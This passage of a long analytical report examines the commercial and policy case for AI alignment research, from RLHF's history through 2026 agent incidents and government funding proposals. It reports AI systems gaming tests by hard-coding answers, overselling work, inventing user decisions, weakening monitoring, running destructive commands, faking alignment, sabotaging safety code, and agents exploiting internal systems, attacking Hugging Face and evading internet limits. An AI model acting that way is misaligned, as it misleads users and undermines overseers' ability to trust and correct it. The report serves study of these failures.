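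Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Preference training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

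Customers could see this improvement at once, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's note on the paper, recommended the method even to people who cared only about capability, because it achieved "equal performance" with about a hundred times fewer parameters. That phrase overstates the result, because the raters judged how well the models answered particular requests, and a small model can win that comparison with less knowledge and weaker reasoning. GPT-3 already had abilities that users struggled to draw out, and preference training made them easier to use. Easier access and greater underlying ability look the same to a buyer, but only greater ability makes AI more powerful in the sense that worries safety researchers.

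Preference training also had a drawback, known as an alignment tax. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced most of these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the final stage of training.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) then found that the alignment tax depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models did much worse on standard tests after preference training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions given without worked examples, and no worse on questions given with them. For a company selling large models, the alignment tax on these tests was therefore negative.

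The gain didn't extend to everything Anthropic wanted. Its raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two goals conflicted. A model could score well for harmlessness by refusing to answer, which doesn't help a customer with an innocent question. The commercial case is strongest for helpfulness training, so a company facing competition has a reason to give it more weight.

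### What ChatGPT cost in time

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and had grown faster than any earlier consumer application. Some safety researchers began to wonder whether RLHF had done more harm than good by bringing dangerous AI closer, and Christiano published his defence in January.

He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" and that alignment researchers contribute little to total progress because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, most of it due to RLHF.

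Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. Many other things had also affected investment, such as Google's decisions, better chips and the existence of OpenAI itself, and he thought effects of this size would add up to far more than the total variation. Habryka then explained that he was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year and that new products caused about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation caused by products.

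Christiano accepted that an increase of 2–5% in such a broad total was plausible. He also withdrew part of his objection, because independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes of $10 billion each can account for its variance, since 100 × 10² = 100².

Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, forward by one or two weeks, and that a rise lasting only a year would bring it forward by less than a week. Overall, he estimated that OpenAI would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI money, because more of it would go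 directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this assumption could account for most of the gap. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

None of these figures comes from data on what investors did. Another commenter doubted the total, calculating that spending $50 billion at each of four large technology companies would imply about 55,000 extra staff per company, at companies employing between 100,000 and 200,000 people. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share, but it would also weaken Habryka's derivation of the $10 billion. The argument was over weeks or months, and Christiano's range covers the release of a whole product, of which RLHF was one part.

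Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks lost. He expected Microsoft and Google to be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and regulation to be harder once both were committed. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. A race among more companies could be more dangerous even if it ended on the same date, so an estimate of weeks lost doesn't account for this added danger.

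### Whether supervised training would have served as well

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He credited its success to the chat format, easy access and the public's ignorance of how far language models had come. Habryka thought such training would have been much harder to steer, especially when a company wanted to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things. The blog Astral Codex Ten described how much effort OpenAI put into preventing such remarks in ChatGPT, mainly through RLHF.

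OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF, so comparing the two partly tests the effect of RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Another commenter had tried the older model in several small Turing tests and found it unimpressive, then noticed on ChatGPT's first day that ChatGPT was much better at dialogue.

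The comparison can't show how much either model gained from human judgement, which is what matters for whether preference research sped up AI. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, including the data. More importantly, the supervised training of text-davinci-002 used the model's own answers that human raters had scored highest, so the older model had also learned from people's preferences. A small gap between the two therefore suggests only that the reinforcement learning step added little.

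In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. It insulted and threatened people, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney as evidence for his view, concluding that the next best method had produced a chatbot no company could sell.

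This evidence depends on a guess about Microsoft's training, and Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. It also ran on an early version of GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT. One commenter blamed poor training data, because text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA both lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka agreed this was plausible but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT.

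RLHF's commercial value may come mostly from making the worst answers rarer. A bad draft hardly affects a person who asks for five and keeps the best, but a company answering millions of strangers can lose more from one threatening reply than it gains from many slightly better ones. Average benchmark scores would miss most of that value, so a modest difference in scores between the two text-davinci models is compatible with a large difference in what OpenAI was willing to release.

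### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano believed that other researchers would have developed RLHF eventually. He pointed to John Schulman, who had a background in reinforcement learning. Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at a company with no link to Christiano's circle. DeepMind had used the method for its chatbot Sparrow by September 2022, but this is weak evidence of independent discovery, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on preference training for language models, had moved to DeepMind and helped lead the project.

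A commenter argued that the safety work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it happens sooner than it otherwise would, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano conceded that the benefit of starting early was smaller than he had hoped. Most of the techniques he wanted to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. Interesting results required models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

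He later added a footnote to the post, guessing that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, or a few days in total. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been net negative because it sped up AI development, though he wasn't sure. He thought the harm was partly offset because governments had begun to prepare earlier. He estimated that if AI development were delayed by a year at that point, faster progress later would cancel out half to two-thirds of the delay.

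In the interview, Christiano put more weight on the costs of alignment research than he had in the post. He said that getting AI to do what people want is part of what makes the technology work, so it also helps an authoritarian government that would rather rely on obedient machines than on people. He still judged that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by a year. By his reasoning, a critic has to show that other preparations, such as laws and institutions, are improving quickly enough for the lost time to matter. If extra time were useful only for alignment research, giving up that research to gain time would make no sense.

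### What preference training left unsolved

RLHF gave developers a practical way to train for qualities they couldn't define in code. It made models follow instructions more often and invent facts less often, and it gave researchers working systems for studying subtler failures. Christiano nevertheless warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. He wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure, such as wrong answers that raters can't detect or a model that conceals what it knows.

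The coding example shows why raters matter so much. Suppose the rater can't see the test results and prefers the answer claiming that everything passes. The reward model learns the opposite preference. With the same starting odds, the same score difference and β = 0.5, the model gives the honest answer about 3% of the time, down from 20% before training, even though every step of the algorithm has worked correctly.

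*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model became better at convincing them without becoming better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. A customer who tries a product for ten minutes is in much the same position and may pay more for the less trustworthy model. Flattery can win approval in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o.

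In *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues separated the method's weaknesses into those that better engineering might fix and those that need a different approach. Careless raters and biased samples are fixable in principle. The fundamental limits include people's inability to judge very difficult work and the use of one reward function for people who want different things. A model can also behave badly in new situations even if all its training rewards were correct, because those rewards only cover situations that came up in training. The paper recommended using RLHF as one safeguard among several and called for companies to disclose more about their training to auditors.

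Some critics feared that RLHF would hide problems by removing their visible symptoms. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak raters and check the results with stronger ones. Wen and colleagues took the second approach. Their experiment supports Christiano's claim that RLHF makes such problems easier to produce and examine, but it also confirms that ordinary users may not notice them.

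### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use preference training, but as one stage among several, and often without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023. Their method replaces the score r(x, y) in the loss with

β × log(trained model's probability of y / starting model's probability of y)

The language model then learns directly from the comparisons. Tülu 3's training used this method after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

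Checkable rewards of this kind became central to training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, described in January 2025, by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, and used reward models based on preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters' preferences contribute little to the gains in mathematics and coding from such training, so the acceleration attributed to RLHF in 2022 is a poor guide to what preference research adds to capability now. Checkable rewards are still open to reward hacking.

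AI models have also taken over much of the rating. In 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model compares answers according to written principles, and in January 2026 the company said that Claude helps rank possible responses for training later models. AI comparisons cost far less than paying people for each one. They help with difficult work only if the rating model can detect errors that people miss, and a company still needs an independent way to check whether it can.

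## Reliability: misbehaving AI agents as a cost to customers

Because an agent acts by itself, one that fakes a test result or exceeds its instructions immediately wastes its user's time or damages their software or data, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. Alignment researchers therefore gained a much better commercial argument for their work as AI companies moved from selling chatbots to selling agents.

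### What misbehaviour costs the user

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, then discarded claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

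The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gave a false account of its own work in 23%. Some episodes involved more than one of these problems. One developer asked for a small change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands without permission.

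About 90% of the episodes wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. This share is approximate because the model that graded severity matched the experts' verdict only 64% of the time. The lost effort is still substantial. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Baumann and colleagues (2026) in which developers pushed back in 41% of turns and only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final version.

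Some of these failures have little to do with alignment. In 44% of the cases where an agent misread a request, the developer had left out something important, so even a cooperative agent could have guessed wrong. Failures to follow instructions and false reports are closer to what alignment researchers study. The overall rate of episodes fell, but these two kinds made up a growing share, perhaps because companies found ordinary coding errors easier to fix.

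Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, gives a narrower count in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, its August 2026 analysis of 8,600 sessions. The analysis classes misconduct as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. In 1.8% of the public sessions, the agent severely oversold its work, making it look more complete or better tested than it was. In 1.9%, it severely weakened monitoring or review without permission. One agent was supposed to interview its user about product decisions, but its broken question tool returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions.

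If 1.8% of sessions involve severe overselling, a company running 100 sessions a day would see it about twice a day. The rate was only 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions, so buyers' experiences may differ greatly. Both studies drew on the same public collection of sessions, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### From customer complaint to alignment finding

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, often wrote code that passed tests without doing the task. One user of Claude Code complained that the model kept hard-coding the outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, so the code passed the tests but didn't work for other numbers. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and tried to reduce it in its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

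To measure progress, Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. In one task, the model had to write a function that calculates integrals, and the engineers had planted a wrong answer in the fourth test. The test demanded 0.152621 where the correct value is about 0.8427. A model could report the mistake, or it could add a special case that returned the wrong number. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without an instruction not to hard-code answers and to say if a test was wrong. These are the shares of runs in which the models cheated:

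| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |

Customers could now prevent much of the cheating by adding a few sentences to a request, which had made no difference with the older model. Without this instruction, both new models still cheated in half of the runs. In the text beside its results, Anthropic states that the instruction reduced cheating by Opus 4 more than ninefold. That calculation used a cheating rate of 5% with the instruction, which the company has since corrected to 19%, so the true reduction is about 2.7-fold.

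In METR's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the whole scoring program. METR suggested seeing the scoring program might explain the difference, though the second set may also have been harder. Customers' coding agents can usually read the tests that check their code too.

Later models cheated on harder tasks. MIRI reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of METR's runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of its successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. These rates fit researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that models which stop cheating on standard tasks may start again on harder versions, though they don't prove that the newer models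 are worse than Opus 4, because the tasks differ. A company that stops an agent from cheating on its customers' current tasks may therefore find that it cheats again when they give it harder ones.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which linked test-faking to much more serious behaviour. They took a model trained only to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic used to train its real products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

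The model also picked up behaviors that nobody had tried to teach it. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety study, including a tool for detecting misalignment, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

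The researchers supplied the information about cheating, so the experiment shows that this can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does. Still, it gives safety researchers a bigger reason than refunds to study test-faking, because the fault that annoys customers could be an early cause of faults they would never see.

The researchers tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned in programming work. A company that checked the model by chatting with it would have concluded that the repair had worked. More varied RLHF examples helped, and so did preventing the cheating, for example by making the tests harder to exploit.

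Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. If a model earns a reward by cheating despite a clear prohibition, it may learn that breaking rules is worthwhile. With permission, the same reward teaches it less about deception. In the experiment, permission reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, while strict warnings made it worse. The model still cheated in nearly every training run, so a manager who counted faked tests would have seen no improvement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic nevertheless uses the method to train Claude. Companies will evidently adopt some remedies for hidden faults, at least when they require only a line of text.

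Dubiński and colleagues warn in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies for misalignment, including inoculation prompting, can leave a model that behaves well until something in its instructions or surroundings triggers the misalignment.

A later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found a related pattern in a model the size of Claude Opus. The researchers trained it on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It remained aligned in tests without a clear grader. Customers who ask for advice or a first draft usually provide no grader, so they could use such a model for months without a complaint.

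### What the 2026 incidents cost developers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. According to MIRI, OpenAI's models had already exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to control it as administrators. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed their access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the agents were using the system to communicate again, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

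OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported a much wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

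Alignment researchers can use the revenue lost to a delayed release to justify a budget request, though before July a manager could have dismissed the calculation as speculation. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $500 million a month and misbehaviour delays it by three months, so the company loses $1.5 billion in revenue. A $100 million research programme with a 10% chance of preventing the delay would save an expected $150 million. The programme would be worth funding on commercial grounds alone as long as that chance was above about 7%.

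The pauses are weaker evidence that customers discipline developers. OpenAI stopped training because of what its agents did to outsiders and in internal tests, before any customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra. Fear of lawsuits, regulation or further attacks may have mattered more than fear of lost sales. Investors have also begun to worry. Mint reported in September 2026 that growing fears about misaligned AI had become a third mood in financial markets, alongside optimism and doubt about whether AI will be lucrative.

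It is unclear whether spending on alignment rose after July. AI companies do not generally publish it as a separate item, and the visible responses have mostly been containment measures. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. In September it ran a pilot in which Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* team attacked the automatic review system for its coding agent, Codex, to find weaknesses. Both measures cost money, but a company can restrict and monitor its agents without finding out why they tried to cheat. Outsiders could tell whether spending rose if developers reported the staff and computing power they gave to alignment research before and after the attack.

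### Companies that sell safety

Some safety researchers now sell directly to the businesses that use agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that certain products can both earn money and reduce the danger from AI systems that can automate months of research. He wrote it while Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose alongside profit.

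Apollo Research's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. A business that runs hundreds of agents can't review everything they do, so it has reason to pay for a tool that flags the sessions worth reading. *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) invites companies with many agent logs to become partners. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance against AI failures and writes safety standards. Other firms sell simulated attacks or, like Goodfire, interpretability tools.

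Hobbhahn's case depends on two assumptions. The first is that today's research will still apply to future systems, which he thinks likely because he expects them to be larger versions of current ones. The second is that solutions to common problems will also work on dangerous ones. For example, a company may buy access controls to keep out human intruders, and the same controls would restrict a misaligned model. If both assumptions hold, a firm can practise on common failures, where it gets feedback every day, and apply the lessons to rare ones.

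He also notes that IT security is worth about 5–10% of the IT market, and argues that safety could become a similar share of a much larger AI market. He expects that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Investors can often provide such sums faster than charitable foundations. He doubts that purely commercial firms would do the work in time, because they would wait for demand and lack people who understand the more distant risks.

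Hobbhahn acknowledged that the plan fails if too little of the work transfers, and he considered theory and most governance research unsuitable for companies. A firm might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that the developers pay more for capability tests or new training environments. One commenter thought founders should accept such detours, build whatever sells and return to safety with more capital. That advice assumes that the firm's investors and new staff will still want to return. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising product, but said nobody had yet verified in practice that it would both sell widely and help with future systems.

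### The failures that customers don't see

Customers punish failures that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to the supplier. Suppose a company's agents perform 100 million tasks a year. In 5% of tasks, an agent makes an error such as claiming that a failed test passed, which costs the user $10. Once in a million tasks, an agent does something much worse, such as destroying a firm's records and backups, at a cost of $1 million. The company then develops a fix that removes 90% of the common errors but doesn't reduce the rare ones.

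| Per year | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Common errors | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of common errors | $50 million | $5 million |
| Rare failures | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of rare failures | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total cost | $150 million | $105 million |

Common errors fall by 90%, but total losses fall by only 30%. A customer with 10,000 tasks a year sees errors drop from 500 to 50 and has about a 1% chance of encountering the rare failure that year. Ninety-nine out of a hundred customers would therefore be very pleased with the fix, and by renewing they would encourage the company to do more work of the same kind.

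The company can't easily find the rare failure by testing either. It would need to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. That assumes the failure is as likely in tests as in real use, which would be false for a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

The fix could increase the damage, because people give more work to an agent they trust. If use grows tenfold, the agents make five million common errors again and cause 1,000 rare failures, at a cost of $1 billion. Customers may also stop checking the agent's work, and some of those checks might have caught a disaster in time.

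An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. A hundred failures a year could mean one every few days, or all of them on the same afternoon. Failures can cluster like this because copies of the same model share the same faults, and thousands of agents may meet the same unusual situation at once. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents at the same time.

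A monitoring product has the same bias. Suppose that after the fix, a customer group runs all 100 million tasks through a monitor that catches 99% of both kinds of failure and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other tasks. It raises about 595,000 alarms, and only 99 of them, or about one in 6,000, concern the rare failure. A competing monitor that missed every rare failure would produce almost the same alarms, so buyers would have little reason to pay more for the better one.

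An insurer has more reason to care about rare failures because it pools many customers. If it covered all 100 million tasks, it would expect to pay out $100 million a year for disasters that most of its customers never experience, and research that halved them would save it $50 million a year. But insurers set their prices mainly from past claims, which provide no evidence about failures that only future systems will have. They may also refuse to cover a disaster that affects all their customers at once.

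Some harm never reaches the customer. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected from it. The maintainer wasn't paying for the agent, so he had no contract to cancel. In other cases, the dangerous system is still used only inside the company, so customers can't complain about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

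### Whether fixing visible failures will be enough

If developers can make AI safe by repairing each failure as it appears, customers will pay for much of the necessary work. In 2026, researchers openly disagreed about whether this approach can make AI safe, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports both sides.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks language models absorb an understanding of human values from their training text. He also argues that progress is smooth and new models are expensive, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, and developers can fail many times, survive and learn from each mistake. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from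 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* points out that models are still "really nice and somewhat naive" despite increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But he says they are still working "on easy mode", because their models aren't yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. A supervisor who can't judge a model's work can't tell whether the model has been repaired or has learned to hide its faults. Anthropic's alignment researchers have written that they are unlikely to know whether they have succeeded.

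Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, thinks alignment would be about as hard as building the steam engine if developers only had to train away "easily detectable behavioral issues", and he expects them to manage that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the good behaviour of current models does little to rule this out. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers are unlikely to succeed even in the easier case unless they and governments take the risk of extinction more seriously. *How hard a problem is alignment?* takes a middle position. Its author guesses that the work is 10–20% complete and is more hopeful than five years ago, but still wants the field to grow at more than twice its present rate.

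The two sides disagree mainly about whether a dangerous system would first fail in ways that people notice and can survive. The events at OpenAI partly support each side. The company received a warning when its internal system crashed, and the world survived the attack that followed. But the agents' activity had gone unnoticed for two months. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used, but this didn't remove their tendency to look for new ones, and they were back within days.

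Anthropic's November 2025 experiment is a more controlled test of the same question. RLHF on conversations fixed the behaviour that chat customers would notice but left the model misaligned in programming work. More varied training worked better. Repeated fixing may therefore work if developers look for failures well beyond the areas customers complain about, but a company that waits for complaints has no commercial reason to pay for that search.

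## Security and public trust: arguments made to governments when interest in AI safety fell

A government has more reason than a company to look for failures that customers can't see, because it is accountable for harm to anyone an AI system might affect. By early 2024, Britain and the United States had both set up AI safety institutes to study such failures. In 2025, both governments stopped presenting safety as an aim in its own right, and researchers who wanted public money had to give other reasons for funding their work.

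### The policy lull of 2025

Governments had devoted earlier AI summits in Britain and South Korea largely to safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance tried to move the discussion from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, welcomed this as a "bracing" break with the earlier meetings. Both remarks appear in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The company had been meeting lawmakers in Washington and found that some of them associated safety with paperwork, delay and lost market share.

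Geoffrey Irving worked on preference training at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK AI Safety Institute, a move he explained in *Why I joined AISI*. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

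The institute kept working on misalignment after it was renamed. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving, who became its chief scientist, describes its research on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. No developer had such defences when that work began, so the researchers had to invent them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. The institute has also recruited more than 100 technical staff.

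In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to test models for security risks, examine foreign AI systems and help American companies resist burdensome foreign rules. Its staff still did some work close to alignment, such as the search for cheating agents that Hamin and Edelman published that December. Both the American and British institutes could continue research under a less controversial name, but CAISI had much less money for it. It gets $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

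In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration focused mostly on speeding up AI, but it also called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness. It argued that developers can't reliably explain or predict what their most advanced models do, which makes the models hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Alignment researchers therefore had an argument that the administration accepted, even though it had little liking for the word "safety".

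The plan recommended these actions without giving them a budget. CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million suggests that little money followed, although that figure wouldn't include anything DARPA spent. The administration was willing to spend on other AI research. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge was 500 times CAISI's annual allocation and came as overall federal research funding was set to fall.

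### Fox's proposal to spend instead of regulate

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, gave governments a reason to fund alignment research while interest in AI safety was low. He begins by noting that 75% of American adults in a 2024 survey preferred safe development to a race for the most powerful AI, but few cared enough to make politicians act. A politician who imposed costly rules would therefore gain little and might be blamed for holding back an industry.

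Fox expected an accident, mass job losses or some unforeseen event to rouse public concern about AI within one to three years. Companies could expect this too, so they had an incentive to make themselves hard to regulate before it happened. They might become too big to fail if the wider economy relied on them, and armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure might depend on their products. Companies might also use AI to build better AI faster than governments could respond.

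Governments could fund research in the meantime. Fox argued that politicians of all parties want to prevent attacks on infrastructure and engineered pandemics, so a research budget justified by national security needs little public enthusiasm. The research is cheap, and countries without leading AI companies can contribute. He didn't assume it would succeed, but if a large and serious effort failed, governments would at least learn that they couldn't rely on a technical solution.

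He proposed a Global Alignment Fund. It would begin with the 11 countries that had founded or promised AI safety institutes, and each would contribute 1% of its government's research spending. Together they produce about $60 trillion a year, and Fox assumes that governments pay for about 20% of all research and development (R&D). The fund's yearly income would be

1% × 20% × R&D as a share of GDP × $60 trillion

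R&D ranges from 0.65% of GDP in India to 4.93% in South Korea. At an average of 3%, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. Fox estimates that existing spending on alignment is at most roughly $400 million, so the total would rise about tenfold. He reached that figure by adding $176 million from charities, companies and universities, $100 million for the safety institutes, and a generous margin for error. He defines alignment broadly, to include preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

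Fox's plan would produce research but wouldn't make companies use it. A developer under competitive pressure may ignore a method that reduces performance, and a government unable to regulate couldn't require its use.

### AE Studio's analogies

AE Studio tried to solve this problem by telling governments that companies would want the results. It first compared alignment to clean energy. Solar power was once an expensive choice for environmentalists, but its price fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and people who didn't care about the environment began to buy it. AE Studio argued that, with enough early investment, aligned AI might also become the product everyone prefers.

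AE Studio then rewrote the argument for a Washington audience concerned with military competition, and replaced its solar panel example with the F-16 fighter. The plane's advocates wanted a light, agile aircraft when military leaders favoured heavier ones, and many air forces later bought the F-16 because it performed well. The company also added RLHF as an example from AI and listed ten papers in which alignment methods appeared to improve performance.

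The solar panel analogy is incomplete because an AI model can become more useful without becoming less likely to deceive its supervisors, whereas a solar panel reduces emissions whether or not its owner cares about them. The fighter analogy is also incomplete, because an air force can test a fighter's agility in the air, but a buyer of AI has no comparable way to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test.

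AE Studio made three proposals:

- Governments could give computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods or publish evidence that they have tested new ones, without punishing firms that don't.
- Researchers could give alignment work to large numbers of AI agents. AE Studio thought this would be worthwhile even if only about 1% of the output was useful.
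- Data centres on federal land, or built with federal money, could have to reserve some of their computing power for "capability-friendly alignment R&D".

It also called for a programme like DARPA's to fund neglected ideas, most of which would fail. AE Studio has a stake in this, since it pursues neglected alignment research itself and says it needs wider government support to expand. The commercial argument also supports this programme less than any other part of the plan. The programme would still be the most useful part for long-term safety, because companies rarely pay for research that will probably fail.

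### The Alignment Project

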